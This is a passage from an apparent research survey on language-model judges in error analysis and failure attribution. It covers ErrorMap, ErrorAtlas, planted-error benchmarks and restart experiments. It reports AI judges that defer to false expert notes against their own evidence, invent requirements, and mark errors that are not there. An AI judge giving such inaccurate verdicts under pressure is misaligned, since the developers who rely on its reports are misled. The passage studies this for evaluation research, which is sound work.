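The judges yielded in three ways. The most common is what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, where the judge finds the right evidence, draws the right conclusion and then drops it. In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the run. The second is hallucination, where the judge invents a fact or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then speculated that the real test would look in a different folder. The third is under-investigation, where the judge stops checking too early. In one case, an agent had analysed a table of 12 made-up employees instead of the real database of about 300,000. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and scored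 the run 25 out of 100 for completeness. After a false report of success, it never counted them and gave the run 95.

Three people independently classified 97 overturned verdicts. Their majority label was over-trust in 73% of cases, under-investigation in 18% and hallucination in 9%. A panel of three models had labelled 26 of the same cases as hallucination, compared with 9 for the people, so the paper's larger model-made counts probably overstate hallucination.

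Some cases of over-trust would be especially hard to spot in an error analysis. One research answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't give its address. The judge let this pass in all three assessments without a note, but treated it as a reason to fail the answer in all three with a false report of failure. Every statement and quotation in such an explanation can be accurate, so checking the quotations would not reveal that the judge had treated a minor flaw as a major error.

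### A note that adds failure categories

Brown and colleagues' other experiment, in which Sonnet 4.6 marked more errors on a failed run after a note asserted them, is closer to error labelling. The list had seven or nine types of error, and the effect is the share of previously unmarked types that the judge marked once it had the note:

effect = (types marked with the note − types marked without it) / (types on the list − types marked without it)

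If a judge marked two of seven types on its own and six with the note, the effect would be 4/5, or 80%.

| What the note told the judge | Effect |
|---|---|
| A domain expert has tagged the run with these errors | 80% |
| An automated checker has tagged it as "definitely" having them | 62% |
| An earlier LLM judge identified them | 38% |
| An automated checker has tagged it as "possibly" having them | 22% |
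| An expert flagged them, and they should be verified | 22% |

In a direct comparison, an expert's plain statement that the errors were present had an effect of 65%, and adding that the errors should be verified cut this to 22%. Some of the additional marks may have been correct, since the runs had failed and nobody had established which types of error they contained. But it is unlikely that most runs contained nearly every error on the list.

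A judge that gives several labels per answer could therefore report more kinds of failure just because its prompt is worded confidently. ErrorMap asks for only one error, so the more likely result there is an error label on an answer that should have none.

### How far this applies to ordinary error analysis

We can still only guess how large the effect is in ordinary error analysis. ErrorMap's wording is milder than the expert's note and usually accurate. Brown and colleagues' judges also assessed long agent runs with many debatable details, while a short calculation leaves less room for reinterpretation. When the same study used a milder note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work, judges reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average. That note may be a better comparison, but it is still a false statement about a different task.

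Researchers could easily test this directly by giving ErrorMap's judge correct answers, leaving the prompt unchanged and counting how often it reports an error. The experiments above are similar, but they measure verdicts or use agent runs. Until someone runs the direct test, it seems plausible that a judge will invent or exaggerate errors in a noticeable share of good answers, and that this matters mainly for models that rarely fail.

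### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to let the judge report that it found no error. ErrorMap allows an empty label, and Kim and colleagues went further by including a category for defective questions. A named category is probably better than a blank, because it gives the judge something to write and lets a reader count the cases. But the judges in Brown and colleagues' main experiment could always choose the correct verdict and often didn't, so giving the judge this option isn't enough by itself.

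Brown and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt or procedure, all with Sonnet 4.6. They also counted how often the note corrected a wrong verdict.

| Addition | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence required for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
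| A second pass that reviews each "failed" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The requirement for evidence, which resembles ErrorMap's requirement of a quotation for each criterion, barely helped. The one-sentence warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. That loss would matter more in error analysis, where the report of failure is usually right. If a model fails half of a benchmark, telling the judge to doubt the result will mostly make it overlook real errors, though the warning looks much more attractive if 40% of the failures are not the model's own. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well elsewhere.

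A validity check avoids this trade-off by examining the question and the grading before the error analysis begins. It also has to run only once per question, however many models failed it. For faults like those in GSM8K, a judge that compares final answers by meaning would probably remove most of the bad cases with little computation. Wrong reference answers are harder to catch because the checker has to solve the problem. The FrontierMath review suggests that AI can now help with this even on very difficult problems, though Epoch AI still had people check the results.

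The third remedy is a blind first pass, in which the judge looks for errors before it learns how the benchmark scored the answer. Yeadon and colleagues used prompts for their physics solutions that allow a comparison of the judge's findings with and without the correct answer. One prompt shows only the problem and the solution. Another is identical except that it adds the correct final answer and tells the judge to use it to find the first false step. The judge also records whether there is any error and how confident it is, from 0 to 100. In another version, the judge sees the solution one step at a time, so a wrong ending can't affect how it judges the earlier steps.

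A blind judge will miss some real errors, so an answer in which it finds no error should get further review before being accepted as correct. Of the 50 failures in the earlier example, 20 were good answers wrongly marked wrong. If the judge found no error in 90% of those 20 and in 20% of the 30 bad answers, it would set aside 18 good answers and 6 bad ones. A person would then have 24 answers to read instead of 50, and only 2 of the remaining 26 (8%) would be wrongly rejected, down from 40%. The 90% and 20% rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the judge and the subject. The method would also fail where the judge makes the same mistake as the benchmark, for example when both rely on the same outdated fact.

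## Who&amp;When Pro and AFTraj: can a judge find the step that caused a failure?

When an answer really is wrong, the judge still has to find where it went wrong, and "the error" can mean at least three things: the earliest mistake, the earliest mistake the model never repaired, or the step whose correction would have led to success. In this invented solution to the pencil question, these are three different steps.

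| Step | Text | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 − 6 = 16 boxes are left | Wrong, but the next step repairs it |
| 2 | Check: 16 + 6 is 22, not 24, so 18 boxes are left | Correct |
| 3 | That is two thirds of the boxes | Wrong (it is three quarters), never repaired and never used |
| 4 | 18 × 15 = 180 + 80 = 260 | Wrong, because 18 × 5 is 90 |
| 5 | 260 | Follows from step 4 |

The earliest mistake is in step 1, and the earliest unrepaired mistake is in step 3. Step 4 is the only step we can correct on its own to change the answer to 270. ErrorMap's instruction to find the first major error that led to the wrong answer mixes the first meaning (the earliest mistake) with the third (the step whose correction alone changes the answer), which caused trouble with the equation about 2001.

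Researchers use all three meanings. *ProcessBench*, a benchmark described below, uses the earliest mistake. *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines the critical step of an agent's run as the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that "unrecoverable" in its results means only that no recovery was observed.

The third meaning is usually called the decisive error. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) defines it as the earliest step at which some correct replacement lets the system go on to succeed. Read literally, this definition would nearly always pick step 1, because a model that sometimes solves the problem could succeed after any correct first step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) replaces a step, reruns the system from there and calls the step decisive if the new run succeeds, but a single rerun can succeed by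 luck. A sound test has to measure how much replacing the step changes the chance of success.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Early language models were much better at repairing mistakes than at finding them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple task, such as sorting words or keeping track of swapped objects. People without special training annotated four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for only 52.9% of the solutions.

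The researchers then removed the faulty step and had PaLM 2 write a different one and continue from there, without telling it what was wrong. As a control, they did the same at a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
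| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, but the random restarts also corrected a fair number of answers because they gave the model another try. So if a model succeeds after a step is corrected, that alone doesn't prove the step caused the failure.

Models have since become much better at finding mistakes, at least in mathematics. The usual test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest step with an error. Like ErrorMap, it stops at the first error because later steps may depend on it. The experts did not have to name the type of error, a task the researchers considered intractable.

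In November 2026, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 of these solutions. The model located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and within one step in 94. It also marked 97 of 100 correct solutions as correct.

This result is good, but the test material was favourable. The 200 solutions came from GSM8K and MATH, the two easier parts of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues had also discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of up to five experts agreed on a location, which removed the most disputable cases before any model was tested. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that on linear equations, models that checked standard solutions well often failed to locate the first invalid step when a solution took a legitimate but unusual route.

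The earliest mistake is also not necessarily the cause of a failure. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 51.8% of the olympiad-level Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained an error, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K. The models that wrote these solutions are old, but the errors did not prevent a correct answer.

### Planting an error to know where it is

An agent's run can have more than 100 steps, and an early misunderstanding may become visible only near the end. Human labels for such runs are expensive and not always independent of the judges. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to name the earliest step that directly caused the failure, but they didn't test any corrections. They also saw labels from three language models beforehand. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collects human labels for the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200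 steps, and its annotation screen also shows a judge's suggestions.

Researchers can avoid this by creating the mistake themselves. *Who&When Pro* starts from a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step and introduces an error there. It contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Zhang and colleagues' AFTraj dataset has about 2,300 successful and failed runs by teams of agents. Some of the failures contain planted errors, which the researchers kept only if the agents didn't recover. The other failures occurred naturally, and a panel of language models chose the decisive step in each. One set of model calls proposed candidate steps, and another checked whether each error was real, substantive, decisive and the earliest.

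The location of a planted error is known, but planting it can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for such traces in both benchmarks. Most of their experiments used the 311 Who&When Pro runs by ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one planted error.

In one of these runs, the agent has to find a book and put it on the sofa. At step 7, it notes that a drawer is empty and that it must keep looking. At step 8, where the error was planted, it reasons that the book "has been accounted for" and heads for the sofa. To check the claim about the book, a judge has to compare step 8 with the earlier steps.

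| Method | What it sees | Planted error found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The whole run | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The whole run | 57.2% |
| o3 | The whole run | 56.3% |
| Word classifier | One step at a time | 100% |
| "Choose the last step with reasoning" | Only which steps contain reasoning | 99.7% |

The word classifier gives each word and pair of words a weight, adds up the weights in each step and picks the step with the highest total. Xu and Gao trained it on runs of other tasks. Words such as "already", "now" and "keeps" get high weights, but the classifier cannot check whether the agent ever saw the book. On runs by another agent, smolagents, it found 95.2% of the planted errors from the reasoning alone.

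This undermines the benchmark because a high score is supposed to show that a judge can check one step against the others. A program that cannot make that comparison got every case right, so even a perfect score is not evidence that a judge can make it. The word classifier would also rank far above three capable language models on a leaderboard.

Some planted errors are real mistakes that are visible in the step itself, as when the agent argues that a CD will do in place of a cellphone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't separate plainly stated mistakes from wording left behind by the planting. They did rule out stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" as the explanation for the classifier's success, since it still found 98.4% of the errors after they deleted those phrases and retrained it.

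### What happened when the cue moved

The rule in the last row of the table works because of a flaw in the data. In the ALFAgent runs, the steps after the planted error have no recorded reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is almost always the faulty one.

To test whether judges rely on where the reasoning stops, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro write plausible reasoning for all the later steps. The planted error stayed in place, but the reasoning now ran to step 30. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0. The two judges had correctly chosen the old stopping point 361 times in total, and none of those choices moved to step 30. Their modest scores apparently didn't depend much on this cue.

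Judges trained on the benchmark's labels missed many more errors when the reasoning was added. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models, each twice, and all four versions found at least 99.7% of the errors in the original runs. With the added reasoning, that rate fell by 97.7 and 99.0 points for the two versions of the smaller model, and by 35.7 and 30.9 points for those of the larger one. The same text had lowered the larger model's rate by only 4.5 points before training, so having more text to read can't explain the drop.

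Few of the trained judges' answers moved exactly to step 30, the new stopping point. Most of their new wrong answers were steps near the end, so a test that counted only moves to step 30 would have missed the judges' dependence on where the run stops. A team that picked its judge by benchmark score would have chosen one of these models over GPT-4.1, but the smaller one would probably be useless on an ordinary run, where the agent keeps writing down its reasoning after a mistake.

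### Natural failures

AFTraj's official test has 108 planted and 55 natural failures, so the two kinds can be compared. The judge reads a run turn by turn and has to raise an alarm at the turn with the decisive error.

| Method | Natural | Planted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, current turn only | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal states | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
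| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each get 82 answers right, but they share only 36 of these. The tie depends on the mix of planted and natural failures. With equal numbers of each, GPT-4.1 would lead by 51% to 43%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake the classifier now in first place. Developers mostly need to diagnose natural failures, so the column for those should matter more to them than the total.

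All the coding failures are planted and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of task, so part of the difference between planted and natural failures may be due to the kind of task. A panel of language models also labeled the natural failures, so GPT-4.1's 54.5% measures its agreement with other models.

Another experiment by Xu and Gao casts further doubt on these labels. On 320 natural failures from the wider AFTraj collection, a classifier that saw only each turn's role, position, length and formatting chose the labelled turn 63.1% of the time. Agents may tend to fail at certain points in a run, or the panel may have tended to blame certain kinds of turn, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

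### The case for blaming several steps

Xu and Gao count every answer except the labelled step as wrong, which may be too strict. Of GPT-4.1's 128 wrong answers on the original ALFAgent runs, 87 named a later step. After an agent wrongly concludes that it has found a book, it has many chances to detect that it isn't carrying one, and a judge could fairly name a step where it missed such a chance. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their scoring would count that answer as a miss.

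*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the whole field, arguing that the step a reader blames depends on what that reader thinks the agents should have done. A reader who expects a web search first and one who accepts starting with code will object to different steps, and both can be right.

Their evidence comes from three experts who independently reviewed 289 failed runs. The experts judged whether each step contributed to the failure, and when they blamed a step, they explained why and described a better action. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

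These percentages exaggerate the disagreement about causes because they count steps rather than runs. If all three experts blame step 5 and each also blames a different minor step, only one of the four blamed steps has full agreement, even though the experts agree about step 5. In some cases, only one expert may have blamed a step because that expert was stricter or noticed a problem the other two missed.

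In and colleagues scored judges on how well they ranked the steps that experts blamed for a failure. The steps that most experts blamed should come first, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter runs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. The researchers conclude that earlier results were worse because only one step was accepted as correct. *AgenTracer*, for instance, reported that reasoning models were generally right less than 10% of the time.

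They are probably right that a single label makes judges look worse than they are. But their score doesn't penalise a judge for adding wrong steps at the bottom of its list, and lenient scoring can hide large differences in accuracy. On Aegis, a benchmark in which the judge names the faulty agents, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost level with GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Agreement with experts also can't show whether a different action at the blamed step would have prevented the failure.

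### Restarting the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting agents partway through failed runs. They used 47 failures by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and chose only tasks that the model solved in some attempts and not in others. For each run, they reconstructed the state of the computer after many of the steps and let the agent continue from there several times. The share of successful continuations estimates V(t), the chance of success after step t. The damage done at a step is then

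drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in 0 of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was a file search that led the agent towards the wrong part of the program.

Four OpenAI models then read the full runs and marked the first mistake. At 107 of the 162 steps they marked (66%), the measured chance of success didn't drop. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop, and in 26 of the others the judge found no mistake. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for only 21 of the 57 runs (47 failures and 10 successes). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52 of the 57, but each reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs.

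A human annotator did not do clearly better. Shen and colleagues measured the drop at ten of the annotator's labels and found no drop at five. With a second, weaker agent, the four judges' labels showed no drop in 63% of cases.

Part of the mismatch arises because the judges had to name the first mistake, which can be harmless, like step 1 of the pencil solution. Another 43 of the 162 labels came too late, when the agent's chance of success was already so low that it could barely drop further. The largest drop is also hard to locate. In simulations, the researchers' procedure identified it exactly only 28% of the time, so the figure of 7 in 188 deserves less weight than the 66%.

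Shen and colleagues repeated steps without correcting them, so their method finds places where an agent did worse than usual, but it can also miss mistakes that the agent makes every time. Suppose a model always calculates 18 × 5 as 80. If we restart it just before that step, it makes the same mistake and answers 260 again. Its chance of success is zero both before and after the step, so there is no drop, even though correcting the step would give 270. Choosing tasks that the agent sometimes solves reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

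The measured drops were still much more useful than the judges' labels for deciding when to restart an agent. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting from scratch at the best measured point would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. They estimated that restarting wherever a judge saw a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges would also interrupt runs that were about to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

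The curves also partly support In and colleagues. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for at least half of the loss. When an agent's chance of success falls gradually, a judge that must name one step leaves out most of the explanation.

A diagnosis can be tested directly by correcting the step the judge named, rerunning the model several times, and comparing the results with reruns from the same point without the correction. DoVer, a debugging method that Xu and Gao mention, edits the blamed step and runs the agents again. This takes a lot of compute for long runs, and Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations per failure for their measurements. For the short answers that ErrorMap analyses, each rerun is a single model call, so the same test would take very little compute.

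## ErrorAtlas: what the labels show that accuracy does not

Testing one diagnosis by rerunning the model is easy, but nobody can act on thousands of separate diagnoses. ErrorMap's second stage therefore automates axial coding by having a language model group the free-form error labels into failure categories and count them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used both stages to build ErrorAtlas, a fixed taxonomy for comparing models across many benchmarks.

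### From labels to categories

The same model that wrote the labels, gpt-oss-120b, also sorts them. It works in four steps:

1. Generate: the model reads a batch of up to 500 labels, with the number of times each occurs, and proposes at most 25 categories with short descriptions.
2. Refine: it reads another batch alongside the current categories, rates the list from 0 to 100, and adds, merges or rewords categories where necessary. It repeats this with further batches.
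3. Review: it checks the finished list for overlaps and vague names.
4. Assign: it goes through the labels in batches of 50 and puts each one in the single best category, or in "Other" if none fits.

The process can then run again inside each category to create subcategories, up to three levels deep. For example, the answer about nine planes, labeled "Misapplication of General Position Formula", ended up under "Computation Error", then "Formula Misapplication Error", then "Spatial Geometry Error".

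The prompts require categories to describe a skill, not a subject, so they allow "Factual Error" but not "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". This should prevent the problem Chirkova and colleagues had when GPT-4o put mistakes about money and mistakes about time in separate categories. Refinement can also merge categories, which their cumulative method couldn't do. But the last step uses only the labels, so a vague label like "Incomplete solution set" can end up in the wrong category.

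### Seventeen categories

ErrorAtlas is based on existing results from 83 models on 35 datasets. It uses a sample of about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, or 7,049 failures. Fourteen of the datasets test function calling, in which a model has to call a software tool with the right parameters. The rest cover general reasoning, medicine, tables and programming.

The sorting produced 17 categories. The table shows the ten most common, with their shares on three reasoning-heavy benchmarks for comparison: MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

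| Category | All 35 datasets | Three reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 34.5% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 2.5% |
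| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues highlight "Missing required element", a label they consider common but little studied. The label covers answers that skip part of the question or ignore a constraint, but also cases like GPT-4o's answer about Tasmar, where the reference may require too much.

The ranking also depends on how the datasets are weighted. The three reasoning benchmarks contributed 947 logical reasoning errors. If those come from the same sample, they alone make up 13.4% of the 7,049 failures, so the 9.1% in the table can't be a simple share of all failures. It may be an average that weights every dataset equally. That would also explain why another list in the paper, supposedly in order of prevalence, puts logical reasoning first.

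The categories overlap despite the instructions. When a model works out the right result but picks the wrong option, the error could fall under "Answer selection error" or under a subcategory of "Missing required element". "Inappropriate refusal" also has a subcategory for the opposite mistake, failing to refuse.

### How many errors were about reasoning?

According to Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, about 44% of the errors on the three reasoning benchmarks have "a weak reasoning orientation" and look more like technical problems. They don't list the categories behind this figure. Their counts give the same percentage if reasoning errors include logical reasoning (947 errors), incorrect identification (317), specification misinterpretation (173) and incomplete reasoning (91). The remaining errors are then 1,216 of 2,744, or 44.3%. Other definitions of reasoning errors give very different percentages.

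| Categories that count as reasoning | Share of errors left over |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning and incomplete reasoning | 62% |
| The same, plus incorrect identification and specification misinterpretation | 44% |
| The same, plus computation errors | 22% |
| The same, plus counting errors | 17% |

The 44% figure depends most on whether computation errors count as reasoning errors. The category includes "faulty derivations" as well as slips like 18 × 5 = 80, and most mathematicians would call a faulty derivation in an olympiad problem a reasoning error. The definition of counting errors also mentions "combinatorial reasoning". So the 44% is arithmetically correct under one reasonable definition, but it is weak evidence that these benchmarks fail to test reasoning.

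### Testing the categories

To check the assignments, a meta-judge compared each error's assigned category with another chosen at random and picked the better fit. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but the larger problem is that the random category is usually an obviously poor fit, which makes the test easy. For example, the choice might be whether "Multiplication slip" is a computation error or an inappropriate refusal.

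Suppose a sorting program always chose the second-best of the 17 categories. A perfect meta-judge would reject its choice only when the random alternative was the best category, a 1-in-16 chance. The program would therefore score 15/16, or about 94%, with every assignment wrong. The test can rule out careless sorting, but it would rarely detect a model that kept confusing similar categories. Giving the meta-judge the closest competing category instead of a random one would be much more informative.

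The researchers also rebuilt the taxonomy under other conditions. With a 15% sample and a reworded prompt, they recovered 15 of the 17 categories. With a 5% sample and a smaller Qwen model, they recovered about half. That version included eight of the first ten categories in the paper's list but had no match for "Factual error". Since both the sample and the model changed, we can't tell which caused the drop.

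Even the better result depends on the researchers matching categories generously by hand. For example, they matched "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error" with "Naming/Symbol Error", and "Incorrect Data Handling" with "Unit Conversion Error". They also compared only the lists of categories, so two versions could have closely matching lists and still put many of the same errors in different categories.

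### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers can use a fixed taxonomy to see what changed between two versions of a model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now very old, on HELM Capabilities, a collection of five benchmarks. Sorting all the failures into ErrorAtlas's existing categories, without creating new ones, took about 2,000 model calls.

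Pro's average score was 4.8% higher than Flash's. The breakdown showed that Pro made far fewer computation errors and gave incomplete reasoning less often. The researchers suggest that a customer might pay for Pro when a task involves calculation and use the cheaper Flash for writing. An average score can't support that choice. The labels don't explain why Pro calculated better, so a developer would still have to find out whether a change in training was responsible.

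### Automatic and manual categories on MMLU-Pro

For MMLU-Pro, the researchers generated a new taxonomy instead of using ErrorAtlas. It had five categories: logical reasoning error, factual error, mathematical mistake, prompt misinterpretation and incomplete answer. The benchmark's creators had already sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, so the new taxonomy can be compared with their analysis.

| Manual category | Share of GPT-4o's errors | Closest automatic category by name |
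|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 39% | Logical reasoning error |
| Lack of specific knowledge | 35% | Factual error |
| Calculation errors | 12% | Mathematical mistake |
| Question understanding errors | 4% | Prompt misinterpretation |
| Other | 10% | None |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the automatic shares were similar to the manual ones, except that two automatic categories corresponded to one manual category and the automatic set had no "Other". This is encouraging because the method started from free-form labels and produced much the same list as people did, but it doesn't show that a person and the judge would give the same label to a particular answer.

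In ErrorAtlas, factual errors account for only 2.5% of the failures on the three reasoning benchmarks, which include MMLU-Pro. If just a quarter of the failures came from MMLU-Pro and 35% of those were due to missing knowledge, missing knowledge on MMLU-Pro alone would account for about 9% of the total. The pool includes many models besides GPT-4o, which may explain part of the gap. The size of a category also depends partly on which other categories are available, and some gaps in knowledge probably went into ErrorAtlas's category for misidentified concepts.

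### Visual errors in a current benchmark

Most of these models are several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the mistakes of 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows an image of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, and together they gave 5,552 wrong answers. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of these, mostly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

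Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the 18 models under test, assigned these causes. For each combination of model and question, it read the question, the reference answer, any image and one wrong answer. If a model had failed a question several times, the researchers assumed that the cause was the same each time. They spot-checked the labels, but human annotators did not validate them.

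The researchers then repeated the labelling with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It chose the same cause as the first judge in 84% of cases (κ = 0.81) and attributed 72% of errors to visual perception. This agreement doesn't prove that the diagnoses are correct, but some evidence for the main finding doesn't depend on them. On the original versions of the questions, the models averaged 98% for the mathematical and algorithmic ones and 83% for the vision ones. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision.

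The 73% figure applies only to this benchmark. More than half of its questions include an image, and it includes only questions that at least one model had failed.

The labels also separate failures that look identical in an accuracy score but that a developer might respond to differently. Fable 5.2 found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model had worked out the correct result but then wrote a different final answer. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or overlooked a changed detail in a familiar puzzle and solved the original version.

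### A larger share of fewer failures

Gemini 4 Carbon's results show that shares are easy to misread. The benchmark groups similar questions into families of four, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly in four attempts each. The table compares the model's results at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering.

| | Low effort | High effort |
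|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on 40 mathematical and algorithmic families | 44.9% | 2.5% |
| Failure rate on 51 vision families | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| Vision's share of the failures in both groups | 49% | 94% |

At low effort, we would expect about 18 failed families in the mathematical group and 17 in vision. At high effort, the numbers are 1 and 15. Vision's share of the failures nearly doubles, although the model is no worse at vision and may be slightly better. The groups come from the questions, so a judge's mistakes can't explain the change.

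In general,

share of failures = category's failures per question / all failures per question

A category's share of failures rises whenever its rate falls proportionally more slowly than the total failure rate. Shares help a developer decide which remaining problems to work on, but checking whether a model has improved at something requires the number of failures per question. The comparison of the Gemini 1.5 models avoided this problem by using counts on the same questions. For MMLU-Pro, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared proportions instead, and found that reasoning errors made up a larger share of GPT-4o's failures than of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, which doesn't by itself show which model made more reasoning errors.

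### When wrong labels still give useful totals

The two judges in *Humanity's First Exam* assigned different causes in 16% of cases but reported almost the same total for visual errors. Individual mistakes can cancel out like this only under certain conditions.

Suppose that a judge recognises 80% of real computation errors and also applies that label to 10% of other errors. If p is the true share of computation errors, then

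reported share = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 38% |

When the true share is one third, missed errors and false alarms balance exactly, so the reported share is correct even though about 13% of the answers are misclassified. For a rare category, most of the reported cases are false alarms. If the true share is 2%, the reported share is 11.4%, and false alarms make up 9.8 percentage points of it.

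Comparisons between models can still be useful despite this kind of noise. If one model's true share is 20% and another's is 40%, the judge's labels give 24% and 38%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The comparison is reliable only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both models. If it applied the label to 25% of the first model's other errors, that model's reported share would rise from 24% to 36%, close to the second model's 38%.

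Collecting more answers doesn't reduce such a bias. Beesetty's judge reported one category too often, mainly in three languages, and Pombal and colleagues found judges that were more lenient with their own answers, so unequal error rates are a realistic concern. A good remedy is to have people label a random sample of each model's failures. We can then use the judge's error rates on that sample to solve the equation above for p and correct the total.

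### Changing a system with and without labels

CLEAR's users rated how helpful its results seemed, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used demonstrations to argue that ErrorMap is useful. A stronger test is to change a system using error labels and compare the result with that of a change made without them.

Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, used error categories to improve prompts. They ran GPT-4.1-mini five times on a set of practice questions and had the larger GPT-4.1 sort the failures by their earliest mistake. GPT-4.1 then wrote advice on the ten most common categories, with a wrong and a right example for each, and the researchers added it to the prompt. On separate test questions from six benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 66.1% to 69.1%. The best competing method reached 67.7% and used almost three times as many tokens to find its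 prompt.

They also tested how much the categories contributed, using the competition mathematics of AIME and the logic problems of FOLIO.

| Addition to the prompt | AIME | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 72.5% |
| Advice based on ten unsorted failures | 53.4% | 77.1% |
| Category descriptions without advice | 52.5% | 78.3% |
| One or two sentences of advice per category | 52.2% | 76.6% |
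| Detailed advice per category | 53.7% | 79.5% |

On FOLIO, advice based on unsorted failures produced about two thirds of the improvement, and sorting the failures into categories first added 2.4 points. On AIME, the categories made no clear difference. The advice was tested on the same questions that supplied the failures, so it may fit those questions better than new ones. Short advice on each category did worse than detailed advice from unsorted failures, which suggests that the explanation and examples matter at least as much as the categories.

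*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) used failure labels to redesign agent systems. A search program repeatedly rewrote a system and kept the versions that scored well. Before each rewrite, it received either free-form comments or a diagnosis with failure labels and quotations from failed runs. The labeled diagnoses led to better systems than the comments did on all five benchmarks, by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. On 655 olympiad problems, the final system built with labeled diagnoses solved 91.9% and the one built with comments solved 87.9%, although each result comes from a single search.

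The olympiad results also include a misleading percentage. Cases of poor reasoning by the problem-solving part of the system fell from 42 with free-form comments to 34 with codes, but their share of the labelled failures rose from 53% to 62%.

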